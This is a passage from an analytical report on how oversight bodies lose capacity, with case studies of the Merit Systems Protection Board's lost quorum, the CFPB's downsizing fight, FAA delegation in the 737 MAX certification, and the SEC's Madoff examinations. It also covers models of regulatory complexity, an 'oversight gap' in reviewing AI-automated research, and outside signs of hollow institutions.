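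This argument appeared four years before the largest American lawsuit on the subject, over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Courts have intervened in that case more than one would expect from the argument, but they have also run into some of the difficulties it described.

### A board with too few members to vote

The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees whose agencies have dismissed or otherwise disciplined them. It counts as an oversight body here because it checks whether agencies treated their staff lawfully. Three members lead the board. The president nominates them, and the Senate confirms them for staggered seven-year terms.

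One member of the Merit Systems Protection Board left in March 2015 and another left on 6 January 2017. The one remaining member could not decide cases alone because the Board no longer had a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act. By 1 March 2019 that member had also left, and the Board's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Lack of Board Quorum* (2019) stated that the Board had no sitting members.

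The Merit Systems Protection Board lacked a quorum from 7 January 2017 to 3 March 2022. Its administrative judges, who hear appeals first, could still issue initial decisions. But employees and agencies that petitioned the Board to review those decisions got no answer, because only the members could vote on petitions. According to the Board's *Lack of Quorum and the Inherited Inventory*, 3,793 cases were waiting at headquarters when new members restored the quorum on 4 March 2022, or about 60 added for every month of the gap.

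| Date | Inherited cases still waiting |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2022 | 3,793 |
| 30 September 2022 | 3,284 |
| 30 September 2023 | 1,884 |
| 30 September 2024 | 226 |
| 31 March 2025 | 9 |

The restored Board decided 528 cases in its first seven months, or about 75 a month, and 2,341 in the year to September 2024, or about 195 a month. It started slowly partly because members chose to begin with the cases they considered most critical, including ones that could set precedents for many others. By March 2025 they had also decided more than 1,000 cases that arrived after the quorum returned.

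That recovery suggests that much of the organisation had survived and the missing votes were the main problem. In terms of the boiler example, authority to decide petitions had fallen to zero. Rulings resumed once it was restored, but anyone who petitioned in the first week of the gap waited more than five years for one, and a few people were still waiting three years after the new members arrived.

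The cause of the vacancies is less clear than their effect. Government Executive's *Federal employee appeals board has nearly eliminated the backlog* (2024) blamed congressional inaction. Since a member needs both a presidential nomination and a Senate vote, either the president or the Senate can leave a seat empty without openly deciding to disable the Board. The case is therefore strong evidence of lost capacity, which affected employees with pending petitions in much the same way whatever its cause, but much weaker evidence of a deliberate strategy.

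### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the 2008 financial crisis to enforce consumer law against banks and other financial firms. Most American agencies depend on Congress for funding each year, but the CFPB draws its money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, up to a limit set by statute. If protected funding were enough to keep a hostile government from disabling an agency, the CFPB should have been safe.

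After returning to office in 2025, President Trump made his budget director, Russell Vought, acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The administration then argued that the Federal Reserve could fund the CFPB only out of profits, and the Federal Reserve had been making losses. Former Federal Reserve officials and the employees' union disputed this reading of the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump's Bid to Dismantle CFPB*. Vought told a court that the CFPB would run out of money by early 2026.

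A federal judge in Oregon rejected that argument in late September 2026, ruling that the Bureau's head cannot refuse to replenish its funding. According to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*, the policy was already suspended but had almost closed the Bureau the year before. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that two other judges had reached similar decisions.

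In July 2025 Congress used ordinary legislation to lower the CFPB's funding limit from 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5%, or $466.8 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The Bureau's budget for the previous year had been $806.4 million. Funding outside the annual budget process gave the CFPB a legal defence against its own director, but Congress could still reduce that funding by passing a new statute.

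#### The fight over layoffs

In March 2025 Amy Berman Jackson, a federal district judge in Washington, issued an injunction against mass layoffs at the Bureau. She found that the union and other plaintiffs were likely to succeed in arguing that the administration could not use executive action alone to effectively eliminate an agency that Congress had ordered to exist. In April, after an appeals panel partly suspended the injunction, the Bureau sent layoff notices to more than 1,400 employees. About 200 would have remained, according to KUOW's *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules*. Jackson blocked the layoffs, and the appeals court soon barred any others for the time being.

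On 15 August 2025, a three-judge panel of the same appeals court changed direction and voted two to one to lift the entire injunction. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), the majority held that the union had improperly combined many separate actions by the Bureau's leaders into one alleged plan to shut it down. A campaign of many small steps may leave a court with no single decision to review, which is very close to the difficulty Freeman and Jacobs described. But the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case.

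In March 2026 the Bureau proposed a smaller cut that would keep 556 employees. Its deputy director set out the proposal in a memorandum to Vought, *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* (Gradler, 2026).

| Division | Authorised posts, fiscal 2025 | Staff in post, fiscal 2026 | Staff to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | 523 | 350 | 77 |
| Enforcement | 254 | 137 | 50 |
| Consumer response and education | 152 | 127 | 90 |
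| Research, monitoring and regulations | 228 | 142 | 125 |
| Whole Bureau, including other divisions | 1,723 | 1,174 | 556 |

The Bureau as a whole would keep 47% of the staff it still had. Supervision, the division that examines financial firms, would keep 22%, and enforcement 36%. Research, monitoring and regulations would keep 88%. The total alone doesn't show how heavily the cuts would fall on the people most likely to find a breach and act on it.

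On 19 June 2026 the full appeals court refused to let the Bureau carry out the plan immediately. It sent the case back to Jackson to decide whether the new plan and other recent developments justified changing her injunction (Consumer Finance Monitor, *D.C. Circuit sends CFPB restructuring dispute back to district court*, 2026). The judges did not decide how far a president may shrink an agency without Congress.

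Jackson has not had to answer either. In July the Bureau and the union jointly asked her to wait until the Senate had acted on Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee for permanent director, so that Johnson could decide whether to pursue the layoffs. She agreed on 10 July, leaving the injunction in force. If the Senate has not confirmed a director by 3 January 2027, both sides must tell her the next day whether the pause should continue. The Senate Banking Committee sent the nomination to the full Senate on 17 September in a party-line vote (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*).

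#### What the injunction could not protect

The CFPB still lost nearly a third of its workforce. It had 1,723 authorised posts in the 2025 fiscal year and 1,174 people in post by the time of Gradler's memorandum. HousingWire wrote that the August 2025 ruling led to the dismissal of about 1,500 employees, but the Bureau's own count of its remaining staff contradicts this. Staff can still resign while an injunction forbids layoffs. The Bureau also planned to order staff back to the office after closing its regional offices, which would require some of them to move to Washington. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU jointly seek and obtain stay of litigation* (2026) described this as seemingly a "backhand reduction in force".

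The Bureau also went without a permanent director. Trump nominated Stuart Levenbach in November 2025, and the Senate let the nomination lapse without giving a reason. The federal vacancies law, which is meant to limit temporary leadership, allowed Vought to serve another 210 days after the lapse. American Banker's *With CFPB nominee lapse, Vought continues as acting director* reported that many people had seen Levenbach as a placeholder, nominated only to extend Vought's time. When that time ran out on 1 August 2026, after about a year and a half of temporary leadership, the Bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, became the next acting director.

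The injunction also didn't make the Bureau do much oversight. The news agency AP, in *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (2026), described the Bureau as largely inoperable since Trump's return. This press description doesn't show how many breaches the Bureau missed. But if it is accurate, the Bureau has probably lost something other than staff, since it still has more than a thousand employees.

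### The case for shrinking an agency

Elected governments are entitled to want smaller agencies, and voters may have chosen them for that reason. A regulator would also be hard to hold to account if no election could change its size. Gradler quoted Jackson's own ruling that the public interest in the president's policy aims bears heavily on how vigorously the CFPB should enforce the law. Orrick's *CFPB acting director defends downsizing, calls for structural reform* (2026) reports that Vought told Congress in July 2026 that the Bureau had been "weaponized" when he took over.

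Some of the work probably needed fewer people. Gradler wrote that the previous director had added about 100 employees to enforcement, and that the Director's Office had grown to more than 86 people, most of them duplicating support work done elsewhere. The complaints service, which passes consumers' complaints to companies and returns the replies, was already largely automated, and its staff had taken over the work of colleagues who left. The official who had run the service since it began helped draw up the options for reducing it and was in a good position to know which posts it could lose, though leaders who wanted cuts had requested those options.

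The financial argument for the cuts was weaker. Gradler called it "mathematically impossible" to comply with the new funding limit without restructuring and reducing the workforce. Pay alone had taken $526.4 million of the 2025 budget, more than the entire new limit, so some reduction was clearly necessary, but departures then provided much of it. In July 2026 the Bureau's chief financial officer told the court that the Bureau could keep its current staff indefinitely, as long as spending rose no faster than an official index of employment costs. Vought had earlier told the appeals court that the money would run out in the last quarter of 2026. After the July declaration, the funding limit no longer explained why the Bureau needed to cut its staff from 1,174 to 556.

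Headcount is also a poor measure of capacity, because losing a few people in key posts can matter more than losing hundreds elsewhere. The Merit Systems Protection Board lost its power to decide petitions when one person left. The CFPB lost about 550 people and could still pay everyone who remained, according to its finance chief.

### Policy choice or incapacitation

A fair way to distinguish a policy choice from incapacitation is to ask whether the body can still perform the duties the law requires of it. Losing staff is a policy choice, even if an unwise one, when the legislature has repealed the duty they performed. If the duty remains and the body can no longer perform it, the government has disabled the body without changing its mandate. This test applies whether or not the cuts were lawful and whatever their purpose, so even Congress can disable an agency by cutting its funding while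 leaving all its duties in place.

The Merit Systems Protection Board plainly failed this test. For more than five years it could not vote, so it could not rule on the petitions for review that kept arriving. Whatever one's view of the proper size of government, that cannot be explained as a change of priorities.

The CFPB is harder to judge because its duties vary in how precisely the law defines them. The statute requires a toll-free telephone number and a complaint database, and anyone can check whether they work. It also requires the Bureau to enforce consumer financial law, but it sets no number of cases. Some duties need very few staff. Gradler thought one employee would be enough for the Office of Minority and Women Inclusion, whose main task would be an annual report, and proposed keeping two. An agency that had once worked could publish every report on time and still rarely catch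 a dishonest lender, which would be a case of isomorphic mimicry.

For that reason, investigators should apply the test to each duty separately and consider its purpose. In the complaints service, for example, Gradler proposed no cuts to the small teams that handle complaints and run the companies' online portal. The proposed reductions, some of them to posts already vacant, included six posts in the team that monitors companies and five in the team that deals with regulatory compliance. The service might then process the same number of complaints with fewer people to notice that a company's replies were worthless. Gradler expected automation to free the remaining staff to concentrate on late and defective replies. Reviewers could check which happened by sampling replies from before and after the cuts and counting how many bad ones the staff caught.

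Supervision would need a similar check of whether 77 employees could examine the firms the Bureau is responsible for often and closely enough to find serious breaches. The leadership tried to keep about 200 people in April 2025 and proposed 556 a year later, after repeated defeats in court. Neither figure settles the question, because the leadership wanted a smaller agency. The union has the opposite interest, since it represents the employees who would lose their jobs.

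Statements about intent also conflict. A CFPB spokesperson said Brian Johnson, the nominee for director, would "continue the CFPB wind down", but Johnson told senators that closing the agency was not the intention. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Director nominee Brian Johnson won't endorse eliminating the CFPB* (2026) quotes Johnson as calling the Bureau "a creature of statute" and promising to execute the law.

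In mid-2026 the CFPB still had a mandate, 1,174 employees and enough money to pay them, so the inactivity that AP described points more to unwilling leadership than to a lack of resources. This is only a suspicion, because the departures may have removed skills that a staff count does not measure. If leadership is the problem, a director who wanted to examine firms could start with the current staff, but after a cut to 556 would first have to recruit and train new examiners.

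## Loss of understanding

Some oversight bodies keep their powers, budget and good intentions but no longer understand what they oversee. Their inspectors visit sites and read documents but don't recognise a breach in plain view. This happened to the boiler inspectors who never learned the new designs.

From outside, a loss of understanding can look like capture, because in both cases the overseer ends up accepting what firms tell it. One way to distinguish them is to ask what officials would do if someone explained the breach in terms they could follow. Officials who lack only understanding would act, while captured officials, including those who have sincerely adopted the industry's outlook, would probably find reasons not to.

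### How complexity favours the industry

Policy can drift towards an industry's wishes simply because the industry knows more than its regulator. *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty, 2013) examines this problem through the debate over financial reform after the 2007 crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up large banks, while opponents of intervention wanted to leave the market mostly alone. A middle group, which largely prevailed in the Dodd-Frank reform law, wanted to keep the industry's structure but give regulators more capacity and power to monitor it. The group's approach depends on regulators being able to understand what they monitor.

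McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) presents the argument as a mathematical model. A legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The field is complex, meaning that the firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do. The agency finds it very difficult to develop its own expertise and can learn only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself. As complexity increases, the agency's decisions move closer to what the firm would prefer, even without bribery or ill will.

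An example, which is not McCarty's, shows how the drift could happen. Suppose an inspectorate must set pressure limits for ten types of boiler, and the manufacturers always ask for a limit 20 units above the safe one. If the inspectors can test eight types themselves, they correct those eight and accept the manufacturers' figures for the other two, so the limits are on average 4 units too high. If new designs mean they can test only two types, the average error rises to 16 units, even though the inspectors are as honest as before. They could lower every figure they cannot test, but they would have to guess by how much.

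An agency that does not understand a firm may not solve the problem by being tougher on it. In McCarty's model, a firm puts less effort into regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will exploit what that effort produces. The agency learns by monitoring the same effort, so a hostile agency may have less to learn from.

The model does not estimate how many regulators are in this position. Its most questionable assumption is that the agency has no other source of knowledge. *Policy Development Monopolies*, a model of decision makers who depend on one skilled actor for good proposals, suggests that they can respond by building expertise in-house, delegating to someone whose preferences counterbalance that actor's, or encouraging competition between experts who want different things. Competition helps less when every firm in an industry wants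 the same weak rule.

Investigators could look for McCarty's mechanism by comparing a regulator's decisions on questions it can check for itself with its decisions on questions it cannot. A regulator that often overrules firms on questions it can check, but almost never on the others, probably lacks the understanding to challenge them. If it defers to firms on both, unwillingness is the more likely explanation.

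### Delegated certification

Aviation regulators have long drawn on the expertise of the companies they oversee. In delegated certification, a company's own staff carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. American law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed to issue a certificate. At Boeing, employees called engineering unit members decided for the FAA whether parts of Boeing's designs complied with the rules. A small FAA office supervised them and made the decisions the FAA had not delegated.

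After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. According to their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation, while the FAA office supervising it had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The FAA had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of these staff were new and had limited experience of the work.

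A supervisor does not have to repeat all the work, so the numbers alone are not proof that supervision failed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. But it found that the FAA's engineers may have lacked the technical insight to assess compliance because they had been so little involved. Delegation can therefore lead to more delegation, because engineers who hand over a task learn less about it and have more reason to hand over the next one.

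The FAA initially delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and later delegated more. Boeing's procedures also made it harder for the FAA to learn from the people doing the work. Engineering unit members had to try to resolve difficulties inside Boeing first, and they had to submit a summary of any conversation with an FAA engineer.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

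The 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its flight-control computer included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where the nose tended to pitch up as the aircraft approached a stall. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. A false reading could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

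Different FAA offices knew different things about the changes to MCAS. The Department of Transportation's inspector general compiled a timeline of the certification (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). According to Insurance Journal (2020), the timeline showed that the FAA's flight-test staff knew MCAS had a wider range, but Boeing had not pointed out the revisions to the FAA's certification engineers. The FAA official who approved removing references to MCAS from pilot manuals said nobody had mentioned the changes.

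Reading the paperwork more carefully might not have helped the FAA much. Boeing wrote many of the documents by revising those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them, and some did not mention that MCAS had been extended to low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA technical staff would not have learned key details from the documents, such as which signals MCAS used and how far it could move the controls. The preliminary safety analysis arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design, and the FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment. The FAA had at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but later delegated that review too.

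The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November telling airlines to give pilots a procedure for such failures. In January 2019 it began its first detailed analysis of MCAS, and several certification engineers said this was the first time anyone had shown them a full picture of how it worked, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

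### Was it ignorance or deference?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's work independently. The panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The audit also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so the process could be completed without the FAA fully understanding the system.

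The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) was harsher. Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records. They described the FAA's oversight as "grossly insufficient" and attributed this to regulatory capture. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the report also said that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan.

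Boeing's withholding of information from the FAA is strong evidence that it acted in its own interest, but deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it. A company has less need to hide a dangerous design from officials who would approve it anyway. Carpenter and Moss would require evidence that Boeing had turned the FAA's decisions away from the public interest, not only that it had kept the agency badly informed.

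NPR's *Watchdog Faults FAA For 'Significant Misunderstanding' Of Flight System* (2021) reported that the inspector general found FAA management "too deferential to Boeing". Some FAA staff described managers who seemed to agree with them in internal meetings, then decided in Boeing's favour after talking to the company. The 737 MAX kept flying for weeks after the January analysis began. Poor understanding still seems the best explanation for the FAA's failure to question MCAS before 2017, but better-informed engineers might have been overruled anyway.

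### Delegation since the crashes

The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes the work of a separate team of aircraft safety, systems and flight-test experts, which the FAA appointed to give it a second opinion on Boeing's redesign of MCAS. But Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. A regulator that organises its own test can still lose its independence if the company can influence how the test is run.

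Congress tightened the rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now review and validate the assumptions about how people will respond to a critical system before it delegates compliance findings on that system. The Act also gave the FAA a say over which company employees act on the agency's behalf. These changes address the MCAS failure directly, since Boeing had counted on pilots to recognise a malfunction and respond correctly.

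In 2019 the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, in alternating weeks. The certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly, so they are a check on manufacturing and would not necessarily reveal a flaw in the design.

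Two of the 14 recommendations in the inspector general's 2021 audit are still listed as open. One is to update the rule for certifying changes to existing aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology, which was central to the MCAS case. Ending delegation is not a realistic alternative. In *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee*, the panel's chairman, Hart (2019), expected regulators to need delegation more as they struggle to hire and keep leading technologists.

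### The Madoff examinations

Bernard Madoff's fraud required far less technical knowledge to detect. Madoff, a New York stockbroker, told clients he was trading shares and options for them, but paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits, which is known as a Ponzi scheme. The fraud lasted until he confessed in December 2008. The inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, described the agency's failure in *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009).

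The SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. One complainant, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos, approached the agency several times from 2000 onward. In 2005 he sent it a list of about thirty warning signs and argued that Madoff was probably running a Ponzi scheme.

An SEC team in Washington opened an examination after a hedge fund manager raised doubts about Madoff's trading. The team focused on front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders) because that was what it knew about. The examiners drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for independent trading data, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. The SEC's New York office later began its own examination without knowing about Washington's, and learned of it from Madoff.

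The New York examiners made one outside check. They asked a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear trades about his account, and it reported no activity for the period. The examiners assumed he must have traded through other firms abroad.

The enforcement investigation that followed Markopolos's 2005 complaint relied mainly on a staff attorney who had recently finished law school and joined the SEC 19 months earlier. In May 2006 Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the Depository Trust Company, which holds central records of share ownership. He later told the inspector general that he had expected this to expose him. The investigators never asked the depository whether the shares existed. An SEC lawyer testified that after Madoff confessed, it took only a few days and a phone call to confirm that he had not made the trades.

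The inspector general found no evidence that improper connections with Madoff had influenced the examiners or investigators, which weakens the case for capture. But McCarty's argument does not fit well either, because the crucial fact was simple and a neutral third party held the records. The staff lacked basic investigative knowledge, such as which claim to test and where to test it.

A lack of understanding does not fully explain the failure. Markopolos had explained the likely fraud, and the SEC still did not verify the trades. Heavy workloads, poor coordination and Madoff's standing in the industry may all have contributed. It is also unclear whether the agency had lost the necessary skill or never had it. In 1992, an inexperienced SEC team looked at Depository Trust Company records but obtained them from Madoff instead of from the company, which was much the same mistake as the missed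 check in 2006.

### How much an overseer needs to understand

An overseer can rely on industry experts without losing its capacity to oversee, as long as it can judge their work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review relied heavily on Boeing. Boeing staff briefed the panel, its pilots flew some manoeuvres during the review, and the company held the compliance documents. The panel met in person for only four weeks in total, yet it found serious weaknesses in Boeing's analysis.

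Boeing's target for a hazardous MCAS failure was a probability of no more than one in ten million. Boeing met it partly by counting a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range, so the system itself could fail as often as once in ten thousand and still meet the target. The panel recognised that Boeing had taken the one-in-a-thousand figure from guidance meant for choosing flight tests, and that using it this way was not standard practice. It also noticed that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force pilots need to turn the manual trim wheel.

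The panel had no maintenance experts, so it made no finding on whether the design was suitable for maintenance. But it had a large advantage over an ordinary regulator, because it already knew from two crashes where to look.

An overseer must at least be able to choose its own questions. The panel could not determine how anyone decided which items to present to the FAA's office at Boeing. It thought MCAS should have been treated as new and clearly brought to the FAA's attention, because it differed so much from the version on an earlier Boeing tanker. A regulator that waits for the company to say what is new may never ask about the most dangerous change.

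The overseer also has to be able to check important answers against evidence the company does not control, and to understand the result. The SEC's New York examiners had independent evidence that an account was inactive, but did not see what it implied. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that people who supervise AI systems can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it.

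These checks do not need to cover everything. Suppose a company gives its regulator 200 answers, of which 20 are false, and the regulator checks each answer with a probability of one in ten. If the company cannot predict which answers the regulator will check, and each check is reliable, the regulator has about an 88% chance of finding at least one false answer. If only one answer is false, the chance is 10%. Random checks are therefore good at revealing repeated deception, but a single critical omission is more likely to be found if someone knows enough to ask about it.

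### The oversight gap

The work can also outgrow an overseer whose skills stay the same. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, examine this problem in companies that use AI systems to carry out AI research. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved:

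Oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Chan and colleagues use "oversight capacity" to mean the understanding and resources available for oversight, which is narrower than this report's six-part definition of capacity. They leave oversight capacity out of the subtraction because a company may have skilled reviewers and not use them, perhaps to save time or money.

Automated researchers can produce more code, experiments and decisions each week than human researchers. They may also make more errors, and faster progress can make each decision more consequential. All of these increase the amount of oversight needed. Overseers can also achieve less if the results become harder to understand, for instance because they use unfamiliar mathematics.

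In this invented example, a team can review 1,000 pieces of work a week, 2% of which contain a serious defect. The team's budget, size and training never change.

| | At first | Three times the output | Three times the output, and harder to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces needing review | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Pieces reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious defects produced | 20 | 60 | 60 |
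| Share of defects caught in reviewed work | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Defects caught | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Defects missed | 4 | 44 | 52 |

The team completes 1,000 reviews every week, so a report on its activity would show no decline. But the share of defects it misses rises from a fifth at first to 87% in the last column. The team would miss fewer defects if it chose its 1,000 pieces well rather than at random. Hiring more reviewers would help less in the last column than in the middle one, because each reviewer would catch only half as many defects.

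Automation can also narrow the gap. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs, can free people to spend more time on oversight, and may eventually make fewer errors than human researchers. Automated tools could also review work more cheaply or effectively than people. Whether automation widens or narrows the gap overall is therefore an empirical question. If a company used such tools, an outside regulator would also have to judge whether they work.

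Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, some of which bear on oversight. The most direct measure of the gap is a retrospective, in which a company calculates how much of its past AI-generated work had defects, broken down by how closely people had reviewed it. If the defect rate rises while the level of review stays the same, the work probably needs more oversight than before. Chan and colleagues expect retrospectives to take companies more effort than their other oversight metrics. Retrospectives can also be falsely reassuring, because they count only the defects that someone eventually recognises, and a company that no longer understands its own research may record very few.

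## Warning signs that can be seen from outside

When a company's reviewers record few defects, there may be few to find, or the reviewers may have stopped recognising them. Outsiders judging an oversight body face the same ambiguity with much less information. They can usually see its budget, leaders, published reports and announced penalties, but they rarely see an inspection. *Regulatory Monitors*, a law review article on the inspectors and examiners of nineteen large American regulators, describes their decisions as largely hidden from the public and often beyond the reach of the courts. It argues that this makes it easier for presidents, interest groups and agency heads to expand or dismantle inspection than to change rules or lawsuits. Outsiders therefore have to infer capacity from indirect signs, most of which also have innocent explanations.

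### Why silence is hard to read

A calculation with invented numbers suggests that a year with no reported problems is weak evidence, both for critics who call an overseer inactive and for supporters who credit it with a safe industry. Suppose that under a working body a serious breach exists in 20% of years, and the body finds it 60% of the time. Under a hollow body firms take more risks, so a serious breach exists in 70% of years, but the body finds it only 5% of the time. The working body would then report no serious breach in 88% of years, and the hollow body in 96.5%.

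| What happens in a year | Working body | Hollow body |
|---|---|---|
| A serious breach exists and the body finds it | 12% | 3.5% |
| A serious breach exists and the body misses it | 8% | 66.5% |
| No serious breach exists | 80% | 30% |
| Total for years without a finding | 88% | 96.5% |

The working body has a 0.88 probability of going a year without findings, and the hollow one has a probability of 0.965. A year without findings is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely if the body is hollow as if it works. Someone who began with a 20% suspicion that the body was hollow, or odds of one to four, would multiply those odds by this likelihood ratio and arrive at about 21.5%.

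A year with no reported breaches hides a missed one about 9% of the time under the working body and 69% of the time under the hollow one. The frequency of such years differs far less, because more breaches occur under the hollow body but each is less likely to be found, and these two effects largely cancel out in the public record.

A serious finding is better evidence, because the working body is about 3.4 times as likely as the hollow body to produce one in a given year. One such finding would lower the estimated probability that a body is hollow from 20% to about 7%.

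Ten silent years in a row would raise the suspicion from 20% to about 39% if the years were independent, but they probably aren't. If a breach persists, inspectors who missed it in the first year may miss it again in the second for the same reason. Some industries are also safe for a decade at a time, whoever oversees them.

A lack of reported breaches is much stronger evidence that an oversight body is hollow where breaches are common. A working inspectorate that covers 10,000 restaurants should find a serious breach in, say, 99% of years. If a hollow one would still do so in 60% of years, a year without such a finding is forty times as likely with a hollow inspectorate as with a working one. It would raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that the inspectorate is hollow from 20% to about 91%. Outsiders therefore need to estimate roughly how many breaches a working body would normally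 find. This is easiest for food hygiene or tax, and hardest for rare disasters, where oversight may matter most.

### Counting what a body does

Many overseers answer doubts about their performance by counting their meetings, inspections, reports, fines or other activities. Shipton (2025), in *The Regulatory State*, argues that regulators often have to report such outputs, while assessments rarely refer to whether the regulators achieved their objectives. This is a general argument about regulators in democracies and includes no figures on how common the practice is.

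A count of decisions can reveal a complete stoppage if it covers the right activity. While the Merit Systems Protection Board had no quorum, its members could not decide petitions, but its administrative judges kept issuing initial decisions. The stoppage would have been visible only in a separate count of petitions decided by the members, because a total for the whole organisation would have included the judges' decisions.

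The political scientist Julia Gray measured how far activity and results can diverge in 70 international economic organisations (*Life, Death, or Zombie?*, 2018). Each had a secretariat and aimed for at least free trade among its members. Gray classified each organisation for every year it existed from 1948 to 2013.

Gray counted an organisation as dead in any year when the *Yearbook of International Organizations* did not list it or listed it as inactive. For the others, Gray compared the members' trade with one another to the amount predicted by a gravity model, a standard economic tool that estimates how much two countries should trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a common border, language or colonial past. An organisation was alive if it held at least one meeting that year and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It was a "zombie"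 if it was still active but its members traded less than predicted.

About 52% of the organisations were alive, nearly 38% were zombies and about 10% were dead. These shares combine all the years, and an organisation could move between categories. The Mano River Union, which links Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea, went from dead to zombie in 1992, when it began meeting more often. It did not count as alive because its members still traded little. Someone who looked only for signs of activity would have counted the zombies as living and concluded that about 90% of the organisations were functioning.

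The 38% figure covers organisations that promote trade, so it does not estimate how many regulators are hollow. No secretariat controls how much its members buy from one another. Many of the countries belong to several overlapping agreements, so some organisations classed as "living" may have contributed nothing to the trade they were judged on. Others may have been useful in ways the measure missed. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, made little progress on trade but built what many observers consider the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa.

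To find out what distinguished the living organisations, Gray also looked at the quality of their staff and their autonomy. Nobody had comparable data on staff quality, so Gray used the hardship pay that the US State Department offers its own staff in each secretariat's city, as an indication of how hard it may be to attract good people there. The allowance was zero for Brussels, 25% for Jakarta and 50% for Freetown. Gray measured autonomy on a scale of what each bureaucracy could do in practice, from having no institutions of its own to being the main decision-maker.

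Organisations in less attractive cities were more likely to be zombies, and more autonomous ones were more likely to be alive. But when Gray compared zombies with all other organisations, the link with autonomy was too weak to distinguish from chance. Gray doubted that governments were putting organisations they didn't care about in unattractive cities, partly because a city can change after it is chosen. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when Guyana was about as well off as other members. The country later became one of the poorest in the hemisphere, and its capital became violent. A 2012 review commissioned by CARICOM heard that the secretariat had once attracted the "cream of the crop". By then, young professionals were staying just long enough to improve their CVs, and many of the committed senior staff were past retirement age.

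#### Comparing a body with its own past

A common standard for activity can mislead because organisations do such different things. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, therefore proposes comparing each organisation with its own recent past. The analyst chooses two things to track, usually meetings and outputs, and records whether each is falling, steady or rising. For a tribunal, the analyst might need to count resolved cases instead. The combination of the two trends suggests which of four states the organisation is in.

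| | Fewer meetings | Steady meetings | More meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer outputs | Decline | Stagnation | Stagnation or transition |
| Steady outputs | Stagnation | Life | Stagnation or transition |
| More outputs | Change | Change | Life, with growth |

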